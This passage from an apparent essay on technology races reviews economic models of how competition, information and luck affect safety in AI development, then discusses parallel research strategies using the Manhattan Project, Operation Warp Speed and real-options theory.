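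If all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its lead. Suppose the leader is Δ ahead and chooses a safety level of s. The second team could overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, which would also be its chance of winning safely. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. It will let the leader win only if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, so the most safety the leader can choose without being overtaken is Δ/e. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses 50% safety, and a leader that is barely ahead chooses almost none. Averaged over all the leads that two random teams might have, the risk is 52%.

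The same formulas give the risk of disaster in other cases:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, μ = 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, μ = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, μ = 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Risk is lowest in every row when teams know nothing about capability. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the big risks, but they seldom win. When teams also know each other's, they take big risks whenever their capabilities are close, even if both are strong. Full knowledge is therefore twice as dangerous as partial knowledge in the third row, where capability matters more. At an enmity of 0.5, full knowledge is safer than partial knowledge, because a lead of 0.5 is then enough for the leader to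 take every precaution.

In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams were close to complete ignorance, because the teams knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Companies now compare their models on public tests every few weeks, so the other two columns probably describe them better.

### Luck and leads

In this model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Real races involve more luck. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let the better team win only some of the time, and call how reliably it wins "decisiveness". The term does not refer to whether arriving first settles the rivalry. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead does more to determine who wins.

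Two evenly matched teams with an enmity of 1 show why. If m is decisiveness, a team that is d ahead on score has odds of exp(md) to 1 of winning. When the teams are level, a tiny cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by mε/4. Each extra win is worth s, the team's safety level, but the cut lowers the value of the wins it would have had anyway by ε/2. The gain and loss balance at a safety of 2/m, so the teams settle there. If m is 2 or less, they take every precaution. At an m of 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins 65% of the time, they take a third of full precautions. At 20, where the same lead wins 88% of the time, they take a tenth.

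Luck also changes how information affects safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that countries that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or find that they are close and cut corners. Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness (m). Emery, Park and Trager's earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example with two teams and an enmity of 0.9, in which public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, public knowledge makes teams that are far apart much more careful, while teams that know only their own capability don't learn that they could compete less. Knowing no team's capability, not even one's own, is still at least as safe as either.

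The draft also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser's technology is dangerous too, each team takes fewer precautions, partly because it can rely on the other team's precautions. This version seems closer to AI, where several companies have powerful models at once.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is in this sense. If progress comes mostly from adding computing power to known methods, the side with more computing power will usually win, and a close race is very dangerous. If progress depends on ideas nobody has had yet, cutting corners on safety gives less of an advantage.

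Roussel and colleagues also allow for luck in their model, in which two countries each choose to pause or race. They find four possible "worlds". In Preemption, both countries race. Trust is a stag hunt, so the countries may both pause or both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the laggard races. In Safe Harmony, both pause.

Which world the countries are in depends on the leader's advantage and on C, the badness of disaster compared with the goodness of a safe win. The table applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and luck plays a fairly small part:

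| Leader's chance of winning at equal pace | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% | C below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% | C below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A moderate lead gives the laggard more reason to race, so C has to be higher before a joint pause is possible (2.8 instead of 1.6). But it gives the leader less reason to race, so the countries need less trust, and when C is above 4.3 they need none. With a large lead, trust no longer matters, and for middling values of C the leader's caution gives the laggard its chance. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Leaders should therefore worry about Subversion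 mainly when a rival is both capable and very hostile.

Caution is again easier when luck matters more. If Roussel and colleagues' measure of uncertainty doubles, two evenly matched countries reach Safe Harmony at a C of 2.2 instead of 8.9. Their model leaves out the option most companies say they are taking, which is to continue while doing more safety work. Each country also chooses only once, so neither can change course after seeing what the other does.

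### Stopping in time

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and ask why such an agreement is so hard to get.

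In their model, two firms keep developing a technology until each decides to stop for good. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm's technology is, and ends once both have stopped. A disaster wipes out both firms' profits for ever. A firm does best to continue as long as the percentage growth in its profits exceeds the risk of disaster over the same period. For example, if another month of development would add 3% to all its future profits and carries a 2% risk of losing them, it should continue, but if the risk is 4%, it should stop.

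Competition makes firms stop later because part of each firm's growth comes at the other's expense. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if we treat the rates as yearly, the hazard rate for a disaster starts at 20% a year and rises by about half each year. Better technology makes profits grow at 30% a year, and taking customers from an equally advanced rival adds another 50 percentage points. If the firms always split the market evenly, they would stop after about one year, with a 22% chance of disaster by then. If they competed for customers, they could continue for three and a half years, and the chance of disaster would be 78%.

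If each firm can see at once when the other stops, neither goes past this point, because a firm that stops here knows that its rival will notice and then want to stop too. If detection is slow, the firm that stops first loses ground until the other finds out, and the hazard continues in the meantime. Each firm would therefore rather stop second, so both carry on for longer. How much further they go is at most roughly proportional to the average delay in detection.

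If detection is slow enough, the firms may race until disaster strikes. In another of the paper's examples, again with yearly rates, this can happen only if a firm takes more than 15 years on average to notice that its rival has stopped. The threshold is this lenient because the hazard in the example is so high. The firms should expect a disaster within about a year, so almost any chance of ending the race is worth taking.

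Distrust does more damage than slow detection. Suppose each firm thinks its rival might be a fanatic that will never stop. In the same example, with an average detection delay of two years, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give three levels of trust:

| Chance that the rival is reasonable | What reasonable firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 9% | Race until disaster |
| 9% to 17% | Either stop together at once or race until disaster |
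| Above 17% | Will usually stop, because even stopping first is worthwhile |

At 50% trust, the chance that two reasonable firms race for ever is at most about 4%. The thresholds are low because the hazard is high. If the hazard rate were 0.6 a year instead of 1, stopping would require about 38% trust. Two reasonable firms could therefore both know that the technology is more dangerous than it is worth and still race to disaster, because each thinks the other is probably a fanatic.

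Faster detection can make things worse when trust is low. At about 8% trust, firms can still stop together if detection takes more than 2.3 years on average, because neither gains much by waiting to see whether the other has really stopped. If detection takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each firm does better to wait, so neither stops. Stopping first is worthwhile only if detection takes less than seven months. A monitoring system that speeds up detection, but not to under seven months, could therefore break an understanding that had worked without it.

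The model assumes that the danger ends when development stops. If systems already in use stay dangerous, a firm that stops still faces that risk, so only further increases in risk give it a reason to stop. Fudenberg and Koh note that a higher level of background risk could then prolong the race, because the firms have less to lose.

### Letting safety catch up

The model in *Racing to Ruin* includes no safety research, so stopping is the only way to be careful. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) adds a safety threshold that rises steadily as research and institutions improve. There is no hazard while the leading firm stays at or below the threshold. The firms can change speed at any time, and pacing means advancing only as fast as the threshold rises.

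Suppose a firm developing at full speed raises its own profits at a rate of 100% a year and lowers its rival's at 80%. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the hazard is the same however far ahead of safety the firms get. If both firms race, each one's profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than if both develop only as fast as safety advances. If the hazard is below 10% a year, racing is worth the risk to both, and no understanding to keep pace with safety will last.

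A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up 50 points of growth, so racing and pacing are both equilibria when the hazard is between 10% and 50% a year. Each firm would prefer that both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Above 50%, pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing regardless of what happens is not, because a firm with a small lead would gain by pausing even if its rival never did.

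Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it. If safety advances at 90% of full speed, the thresholds in the example fall from 10% to 2% and from 50% to 10%. Patience also makes pacing easier when the hazard grows with the distance from safety, because the greatest danger comes later.

Firms often keep their best models to themselves for months, so a firm that cheats can build up a lead before anyone notices. In the example, if firms discount future profits at 30% a year and the hazard is 15%, pacing can survive a delay of about seven months between building a model and revealing it. At a hazard of 30% it can survive a delay of two and a half years, and above 50% it can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR see their internal models, because the threat of a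 quick response would discourage cheating.

If the leading firm is already far ahead of safety when it considers pacing, it does better to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and expose it to too much danger. In this model, safety also advances at a fixed speed, whatever the firms do. In reality, firms could speed it up by spending more on it, or slow it down by moving all their researchers to capability work.

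### One laboratory's restraint

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate how much difference a common limit on speed would make. In its scenario, three laboratories are going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their combined payoff, it takes 69 months and the chance is about 6%. Also requiring every laboratory to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of 5%, would lower the chance to about 4%.

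The model is better evidence about why laboratories race than about how dangerous racing is, because its racing figures are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then adjusted the value of a head start until the laboratories in the model chose to race at that speed. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

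By Gan's figures, a month's delay lowers the expected payoff of one of three racing laboratories by about 2.75%, mostly because its rivals get ahead. The delay reduces only that laboratory's third of the shared hazard, so the laboratory will accept it only if the same delay by all three would lower the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. If a common rule delays all three, nobody gets ahead, and each would accept the delay for a total reduction of only 0.25 points.

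If one laboratory adopts the slow pace by itself, the risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves. Most of this fall comes from the laboratory reducing its own third of the danger, since the risk would drop to about 61% even if its rivals carried on as before. The rivals reduce the share of their computing power they use for research only from 50% to 35%, because they are still competing with each other for the prize.

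In Gan's model, laboratories fix their research shares at the start, so one that holds back can't prompt the others to follow. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms can see a rival slow down and respond, so one firm stopping can end the whole race. The 27% is a reasonable estimate for a laboratory that slows down when no other intends to follow, but it could be much too low if the others are looking for a chance to slow down too.

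The 69 months are also hard to take literally, because the common rule would cut capability research to 0.06% of computing power while the laboratories' total computing power kept doubling every six months and grew almost 3,000-fold. Investors might not pay for that. If the delay is limited to 12 months, the best common rule takes 30 months and leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, still far better than racing. Even this benefit depends on people learning to make AI safer over time. Without such learning, Gan finds that delay only adds months of exposure to danger, and neither racing laboratories nor a common rule would slow down.

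### More competitors

Adding competitors usually makes a race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' example, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 25% to 70% when no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities. Each team is less likely to win when it has more rivals, so it has less to lose by cutting back on safety. In Gan's model, two racing laboratories finish in about 28 months with a 53% chance of catastrophe, and four finish in less than 15 months with an 81% chance.

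In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar result for firms that must divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them towards speed. They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though building AGI has a negative expected value for them. This can be rational because a firm that stays out may still suffer from a rival's disaster. Tan starts from the same puzzle in *The Suicide Region*. Theories of investment predict that countries facing so much uncertainty will wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up.

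Extra competitors can, however, make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

Merging laboratories, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend, would therefore usually reduce the danger. It would also concentrate power over the technology, which neither their model nor Gan's includes as a drawback. For someone who fears that any winner would impose permanent tyranny, that drawback could outweigh the gain in safety.

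### Whether transparency helps

These models seem to disagree about openness. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge of rivals' capabilities makes a race more dangerous than ignorance does, while Fudenberg and Koh find that hiding capabilities makes restraint harder. Gan goes further and finds that full publication of research would slow laboratories to the pace of the common rule. The table sets out the assumptions behind these results:

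| What competitors can see | Effect on danger | Assumption that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Each other's capabilities, before a single choice of safety | Raises it if small leads usually win; may lower it, compared with private knowledge, if luck matters more | Nobody can respond later |
| Whether a rival has stopped | Usually lowers it; can raise it when trust is low | Each can wait for proof before stopping |
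| A rival's unreleased models | Lowers it | Each can speed up if the other cheats |
| All of a rival's research findings, at once | Lowers it | Nobody can get ahead |

The first and third rows conflict, even though competitors see much the same information in both, because the models differ in when competitors can act. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level once, so a team that learns a rival is close can respond only by choosing less safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can change speed at any time. A firm that sees a rival pulling ahead can respond, and the rival expects this, so it has less reason to pull ahead.

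In Gan's model, publication removes the lead itself. If every finding reaches every laboratory immediately, none can gain on the others by working faster, and each one's work adds to a danger they all share equally. Real publication usually comes late and leaves out the most valuable findings, so some of the incentive to race would return. Gan does not consider that findings would also reach foreign competitors. An American laboratory that published everything might reduce its domestic rivals' incentive to race while helping a foreign one catch up.

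If a laboratory director with a two-month lead told the rival's director exactly how close the race is, and there was no prospect of either side slowing down, both would have a reason to drop the four-month test. It would be more useful for the two laboratories to let each other's inspectors confirm that both are running the test, provided that an inspector could report cheating before the lost time mattered. A report that took three months would be too late, because the lead is only two.

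## Spreading effort over several approaches

When engineers don't know which of several designs will work, they can try the most promising one and turn to the next only if it fails. This saves money, because a success makes the remaining trials unnecessary, but each failure uses up time. An actor that believes its race is decisive may have more money than time. It can then fund several approaches in parallel, accepting that most of the work may be wasted.

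*Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes three ways to finish a project sooner by spending more: adding people, starting later tests before earlier ones have given all their results, and running parallel approaches. Each extra person helps less than the one before, and overlapping the tests means acting on incomplete information. Parallel approaches can also make a plan more robust, because the project survives if the preferred design turns out to be bad.

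### The price of saving time

The economist Richard Nelson gave a simple example in 1961, which Scherer later extended. An air force wants a new fighter aircraft and can't tell which design is best. Building and testing a prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. There is a 40% chance that the design is good, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise it takes $100 million and 50 months. If the air force has several prototypes, it finishes a good one if it can. The averages are:

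| Prototypes | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One | $90 million | 58 months |
| Two at once | $88 million | 51 months |
| Three at once | $91 million | 46 months |
| Four at once | $96 million | 44 months |
| Up to two, in turn | $84 million | 63 months |
| Up to three, in turn | $80 million | 66 months |

Building two prototypes at once is faster and cheaper than building one, because the second costs $10 million but saves $12 million on average by making the expensive outcome less likely. Nelson's comparison left out the option of building prototypes one after the other. Scherer added it, and it costs least of all, so the faster approach does cost more. General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile programme, had insisted to Scherer and others that the quickest approach was also the cheapest.

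The price of saving a month rises quickly as more prototypes are built at once. Compared with trying up to three prototypes in turn, building two at once costs about $0.5 million for each month it saves. Adding a third costs $0.65 million per month saved, a fourth $2.2 million and a fifth $4.8 million. Nelson supposed that the air force would pay $1 million to finish a month earlier, which makes three the best number. If it would pay $5 million, it should build five.

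Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, found the same pattern under much more general assumptions. Suppose there are ten routes, each of which costs $1 million, takes a year and has a 20% chance of working. Trying them one at a time takes 4.5 years and costs $4.5 million on average. Trying two a year takes 2.5 years and costs $5 million, and trying five a year takes 1.3 years and costs $6.6 million. Trying all ten at once takes one year and costs $10 million. Saving the last four months therefore costs about seven times as much as saving the first two years.

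Even an actor in a great hurry may benefit from starting half its approaches now and keeping the rest for later. In Scherer's 2011 calculations, splitting the trials into two batches raised expected profits substantially, while a third or fourth batch added little.

### What another route adds

If each of n independent routes has a chance q of working, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

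Four routes with a 30% chance each give 76%, and a fifth raises this to 83%.

Routes are rarely independent, though. Suppose all four rely on the same new material, which has a 40% chance of being unsuitable. If it is suitable, each route has a 50% chance of working. Any one route still has a 30% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works is now only 0.6 × (1 − 0.5⁴), or 56%. Even a hundred such routes couldn't raise it above 60%. Adding a fifth route that needs the material raises the chance by 2 percentage points, while adding one that has the same 30% chance but doesn't need the material raises it by 13.

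The laboratory director worried about a catastrophic fault might likewise start a second design as insurance. If both designs use the suspect component, the second would not protect against the fault, and the four-month test would be more useful.

Scherer warned in 1966 that when one organisation runs several approaches at once, they all tend to follow a fairly narrow line favoured by its leading professionals. He gave the Air Force's early attachment to heat sinks, for protecting warheads as they re-entered the atmosphere, as a glaring example. Real variety may require teams with different leaders, and perhaps different employers.

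Scherer also gives a rule for how many routes to fund. The nth route helps only if all the others fail, so it is worth adding if

(1 − q)^(n − 1) × q × V

is greater than its cost, where V is the value of the prize. With a prize of 40, a cost of 2 and a 30% chance for each route, an actor should fund six independent routes. If the routes share the weakness described above, it should fund only three. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, reports that early research at RAND found rapidly diminishing benefits beyond three or four routes.

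Overvaluing the prize does fairly little harm here. An actor that believes the prize is 100 when it is really 40 will fund eight routes instead of six. The extra two cost 4 and are worth only 2.4, which lowers its expected gain by about 7%, compared with 18% for the same mistake in the earlier Tullock contest. The number worth funding rises only with the logarithm of the prize, so even an actor that values the prize very highly has little reason to fund dozens of routes, unless each is very cheap or very unlikely to work.

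The rule assumes that one success is as good as another. Scherer dropped this assumption and simulated darts thrown at boards with 100 payoffs each, most of them small and a few enormous. The average payoff was about $7,000, but the largest on each board averaged about $335,000. At a cost of $6,000 per throw, someone with perfect aim would have thrown about 22 darts, while random throwing gave the best average result at about 50. An actor that only needs a working design can stop after one success, but it has reason to try more approaches if the design must also be safe, cheap or easy to build in quantity.

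### The routes to the atomic bomb

In the spring of 1942 the leaders of the American bomb project had four main ways to make material for a bomb and no clear favourite. Three involved separating out uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. Engineers could do this by spinning gas in a centrifuge, by forcing gas through a porous barrier (gaseous diffusion), or by bending streams of charged atoms in a magnetic field (electromagnetic separation). The fourth was to use a nuclear reactor to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, an element chemists had identified only the year before.

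On 23 May a committee recommended pursuing all four methods as fast as possible. It couldn't identify a front-runner and was unwilling to abandon any of them, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), an official history for the US Department of Energy. James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, wrote that discarding some of the methods might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". General Groves later argued that if one method was good and another promising, the project should build both.

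The experts' changing opinions suggest that pursuing several methods at once was wise. In 1941 the British committee on the bomb recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the other methods. In the autumn of 1942 an American committee considered putting all its money into electromagnetic separation, until Conant dissuaded it. Weeks later a review panel ranked gaseous diffusion first and doubted that the electromagnetic method could produce enough uranium to matter. Both methods then ran into serious trouble.

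In November 1942 the project dropped the centrifuge because parts of the model kept failing, and decided to take the other three methods straight to full-scale plants. Groves had to shut down the first set of electromagnetic machines in December 1943 because their magnet coils had shorted out. Meanwhile, nobody could make a good enough barrier for gaseous diffusion.

The project had passed over thermal diffusion, which separates uranium between a hot surface and a cold one, but the physicist Philip Abelson had continued to work on it for the Navy. In the spring of 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested using it to supply the other plants. It could enrich uranium only slightly, but that was enough to make their work easier. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant more than 20 times the size of Abelson's. By the spring of 1945 the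 best arrangement was to pass uranium through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, and finally the electromagnetic machines.

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* estimates what each set of plants had cost by the end of 1945:

| Route | Cost | What it delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | $512 million | Partly enriched uranium in 1945 |
| Electromagnetic separation | $478 million | Final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb |
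| Thermal diffusion | $16 million | Slightly enriched uranium for the other plants |
| Plutonium production at Hanford | $390 million | Plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb |

The plutonium route nearly failed for a different reason. Los Alamos had planned a bomb that worked like a gun, firing one piece of plutonium into another. In April 1944 it received its first plutonium from a reactor and found that the atoms split spontaneously about five times as often as in earlier samples. The chain reaction would start before the pieces had come together, and the bomb would fizzle. By July the laboratory had accepted that a plutonium gun would never work. It had a suitable gun design for uranium, but the plants had not yet produced enough uranium-235 for it.

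Since 1943 a small group at Los Alamos had been working on implosion, which uses explosives to crush a ball of plutonium from all sides. Oppenheimer had treated this as a back-up. Within two weeks he reorganised the whole laboratory around it, although some scientists doubted that anyone could make the explosion symmetrical enough. The designers settled on a final version around the end of February 1945, and the test on 16 July succeeded.

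Implosion, the back-up, was far from ready when the gun design failed, but people had already spent more than a year learning about the problem. Without that work, the laboratory would probably have taken much longer to develop a plutonium bomb.

Groves and Oppenheimer moved people between routes, added a route they had rejected, and combined methods that had been competing. Lenfle argues that economists misunderstood the project by treating it only as a competition in which managers wait and then pick the winner. The uranium methods could be combined because they all produced the same material, at different levels of enrichment. Two aircraft designs would be much harder to combine. Lenfle thinks the combination very probably saved the uranium route.

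With hindsight, the project could have managed without the uranium bomb. The plutonium bomb worked in a test three weeks before the uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima, so the plants for separating uranium, which had cost about $1 billion, did not bring the first atomic explosion forward. But in July 1944, abandoning the uranium bomb would have meant relying entirely on implosion, which might have failed. The case is still only moderately good evidence for parallel approaches in general. The project had almost unlimited money, and researchers picked it as an example partly because it succeeded.

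### Operation Warp Speed

In May 2020 the American government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines. It backed six main candidates of three types. Two mRNA vaccines gave cells instructions for making a protein from the virus, two viral-vector vaccines used a harmless virus to carry such instructions, and two vaccines contained the protein itself. The government also paid companies to manufacture doses before the trials had finished, knowing that it might have to throw them away.

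Regulators authorised both mRNA vaccines in December 2020, although no mRNA vaccine had reached the market before. They authorised one of the viral-vector vaccines in February 2021 and one of the protein vaccines in July 2022, but never authorised the other two. If the government had backed only the more established platforms, Americans would have waited at least two months longer for a vaccine, at a time when thousands of them were dying every day. All six candidates targeted the same protein on the surface of the virus, so having three platforms would not have helped if that had been the wrong target.

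The economist Michael Kremer and colleagues argued in 2020 that governments should fund many vaccine candidates and pay for factories in advance. As a rough illustration, suppose a working vaccine is worth $500 billion, and each candidate costs $2 billion and has an independent 20% chance of success. Scherer's rule would then justify funding 18 candidates, which would give a 98% chance that at least one worked, compared with 74% for six. Assuming independence overstates the benefit of funding 18, but even a much smaller gain would have covered the cost of several more candidates.

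Operation Warp Speed is an imperfect model for racing a rival because it raced against a disease. It mattered little to the government which company succeeded first, and later successes were still useful because they supplied more doses. Unlike a virus, a rival country may respond to a large programme by speeding up its own, and every additional site gives its spies another place to infiltrate.

The harm from failure was also limited. An unsafe vaccine would mainly have hurt volunteers in its trials, whereas an unsafe version of some other technologies could cause a disaster for everyone. If four independent routes each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 19%. An actor that builds several dangerous designs to improve its chance of winning may therefore lose more than it gains. Parallel work on safety usually doesn't add to the risk in this way, so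 it is easier to justify.

### When to concentrate

*The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommends parallel approaches most strongly when a project needs a large technical advance, nobody knows which design is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. If prototypes in the fighter example cost $30 million instead of $10 million, a second one would add $18 million to the average cost and save seven months, or about $2.5 million for each month saved. An air force that values a month at $1 million should build only one at a time. The same reasoning applies to any approach that needs an expensive factory or laboratory before it can produce useful results.

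A shortage of experts can also make it better to concentrate on one approach. Suppose a laboratory has a 60% chance of success if all its best people work on one route. Dividing them among three independent routes is better only if each route would still have more than about a 26% chance. If each had a 20% chance, the laboratory's overall chance would fall to 49%. Money can't quickly fix the shortage if only a few people in the world understand the problem.

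Parallel work adds little when one route is clearly ahead. If the leading route has an 80% chance of success, an independent back-up with a 10% chance adds only 2 percentage points. If each has a 50% chance, the back-up adds 25 points. Trying routes in turn also makes more sense when engineers can learn from each failure what to try next, because teams that start together can't learn from each other's final results.

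An actor should also consider what others are already doing. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which uncertainty justifies some duplication, but competing firms may duplicate too much of each other's work. If a government's companies are already pursuing five similar designs, it may gain more by funding a very different design than by funding a sixth similar one.

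### Which routes to drop

*Parallel Strategies in Development Projects* (Abernathy and Rosenbloom, 1969) describes a parallel strategy as continuing two or more approaches until managers can make a clear choice. But teams that want to keep their funding can usually report some progress, so a clear choice may never emerge on its own. When Groves took over the bomb project in September 1942, he announced that he would decide between the methods by the end of the year, and the project dropped the centrifuge within two months.

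Under a version of Scherer's rule, a route is worth continuing if finishing it would cost less than the value of the prize multiplied by the chance that all the other routes fail and by the route's own chance of working in that case. Money already spent makes no difference. Suppose the prize is worth 40, there is a 10% chance that the other routes all fail, and the weakest route would then have a 40% chance of working. Continuing it is worth 1.6, so the actor should drop it if finishing it would cost 2. If the leading route then runs into trouble and the chance that the others all fail rises to 50%, the dropped route is worth 8 and the actor should restart it.

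This rule can favour a back-up with a lower overall chance of success. Suppose the leading design has a 30% chance of failing. One back-up has a 40% chance of working overall but only a 10% chance if the leading design fails, because the two have similar weaknesses. Another has a 20% chance whether or not the leading design works. The first back-up adds 3 percentage points to the chance that at least one design succeeds, and the second adds 6. A manager who ranked the back-ups by their overall chances of success would drop the second, even though it adds more.

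Since the best route can change, it is often worth a small effort to keep a dropped approach recoverable. The Navy did this by accident for the Manhattan Project when it kept funding thermal diffusion. Oppenheimer did it deliberately after the plutonium gun failed. On 18 July 1944, he told Groves that the laboratory should start closing down the work on purifying plutonium for the gun, but should keep the essential people and equipment because the measurements were new and might be wrong. For the next month, the laboratory had to be able to restart the work with a delay of no more than a month.

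## Deciding what to commit to before testing is finished

Los Alamos paid to keep an option open when it kept the people and equipment it would need to restart the plutonium gun. Economists call this a real option, by analogy with a financial option, which gives its holder the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. An irreversible commitment uses up the option, so the option's value is part of the cost of committing.

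Suppose a factory costs 100 to build. It will be worth 160 if a new design passes its tests and 60 if it fails, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Building now gains 10 on average. Waiting for the results, and building only if the design passes, gains 60 half the time, or 30 on average. The actor should wait, even though building now would be profitable on average.

But a rival might build first and leave no room for a second factory. Waiting is then worth 30 times the chance that the rival holds off, so building now is better if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to build first. Moving early to forestall a rival is called preemption.

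### When waiting survives competition

*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. If two firms both gain by being first, each wants to adopt just before the other, so the adoption date gets earlier and earlier. This stops only when adopting first would be so premature that it is worth no more than adopting second. But if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms can wait for the date that suits them best, because neither would gain by adopting sooner.

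The economist Helen Weeds applied this to research. In her model, two firms can each pay 100 to start work towards the same patent, whose value rises and falls unpredictably. Research would only just break even if it started today, so the whole value of the opportunity comes from being able to wait. Weeds (2002), in *Real Options and Game Theory*, calculates what the two firms' opportunities are worth together:

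| Yearly variation in the patent's value | Yearly success rate of research | Value if one firm owns both | Value if the firms are rivals | What the rivals do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 40 | 12 | One invests early |
| 25% | 20% | 40 | 5 | One invests early |
| 25% | 50% | 40 | 1 | One invests early |
| 35% | 10% | 51 | 47 | Both wait |

A head start is worth more when research succeeds quickly, and the fear of losing it removes almost all the value of waiting. But waiting becomes valuable enough for both rivals to hold back when the patent's value is more uncertain.

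Competing firms can hold back because starting early provokes a response. Once one firm begins, the other may lose its chance altogether, so it starts sooner than it otherwise would and the first firm's head start is brief. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, compares the firms to long-distance runners, who stay in a pack until near the end because anyone who breaks away early only makes the others speed up.

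Waiting therefore tends to be better when the future is very uncertain, the first mover's advantage is temporary and the rival would respond quickly. Committing early tends to be better when the advantage lasts or an early move would discourage the rival. Believing that a race is decisive largely means believing that the advantage will last, so it favours committing early. But if an actor expects its rival to respond with a crash programme, committing early may start the race it fears. Irreversibility makes mistakes more damaging, but it can also make a first mover's position harder to challenge.

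### What overlap buys

Most projects can commit to part of the work early. Suppose a careful plan finishes all testing before production starts, while an overlapping plan starts production during testing and saves 12 months. There is a 40% chance that the tests will reveal a flaw in what the factory has already built, which would take 9 months to repair. The overlapping plan then has a 60% chance of finishing 12 months earlier than the careful one and a 40% chance of finishing 3 months earlier.

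| When the rival finishes | Careful plan wins | Overlapping plan wins |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months before the careful plan | Never | Never |
| 10 months before | Never | 60% of the time |
| 2 months before | Never | Always |
| After the careful plan | Always | Always |

Overlap saves 8.4 months on average, but the average is a poor guide to when overlap helps. Overlap beats a rival due 10 months before the careful plan more often than not, even though the average saving is shorter than that. Against a rival due after the careful plan, overlap has no benefit, and the actor still has to pay for any repairs.

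If all four dates in the table are equally likely, overlap raises the chance of winning from 25% to 65%. With a prize of 40, this increase is worth 16. Since the actor needs repairs only 40% of the time, overlap is worthwhile as long as repairs cost less than 40. This calculation assumes that the rival doesn't overlap too. If a rival due 2 months early adopts the same method, with the same independent risk of a flaw, the actor wins only when its own product is sound and the rival's isn't, which happens 24% of the time.

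The calculation fails if nobody can repair the flaw. Suppose the flaw stays hidden until the technology is in use and then causes a disaster. With no repair to delay it, the overlapping plan always finishes 12 months early and looks better on a schedule chart than before, but 40% of its wins now end in disaster.

On the earlier scale, where a safe win is 1 and a disaster is 0, such a win is worth 0.6. If the rival's technology is 90% safe and enmity is 0.2, losing to the rival is worth 0.72. The actor should therefore choose the careful plan even if the rival is certain to beat that plan. Overlap becomes the better choice only when enmity is above one-third. If the rival is due after the careful plan would finish, overlap lowers the value of winning by 0.4 and brings no benefit.

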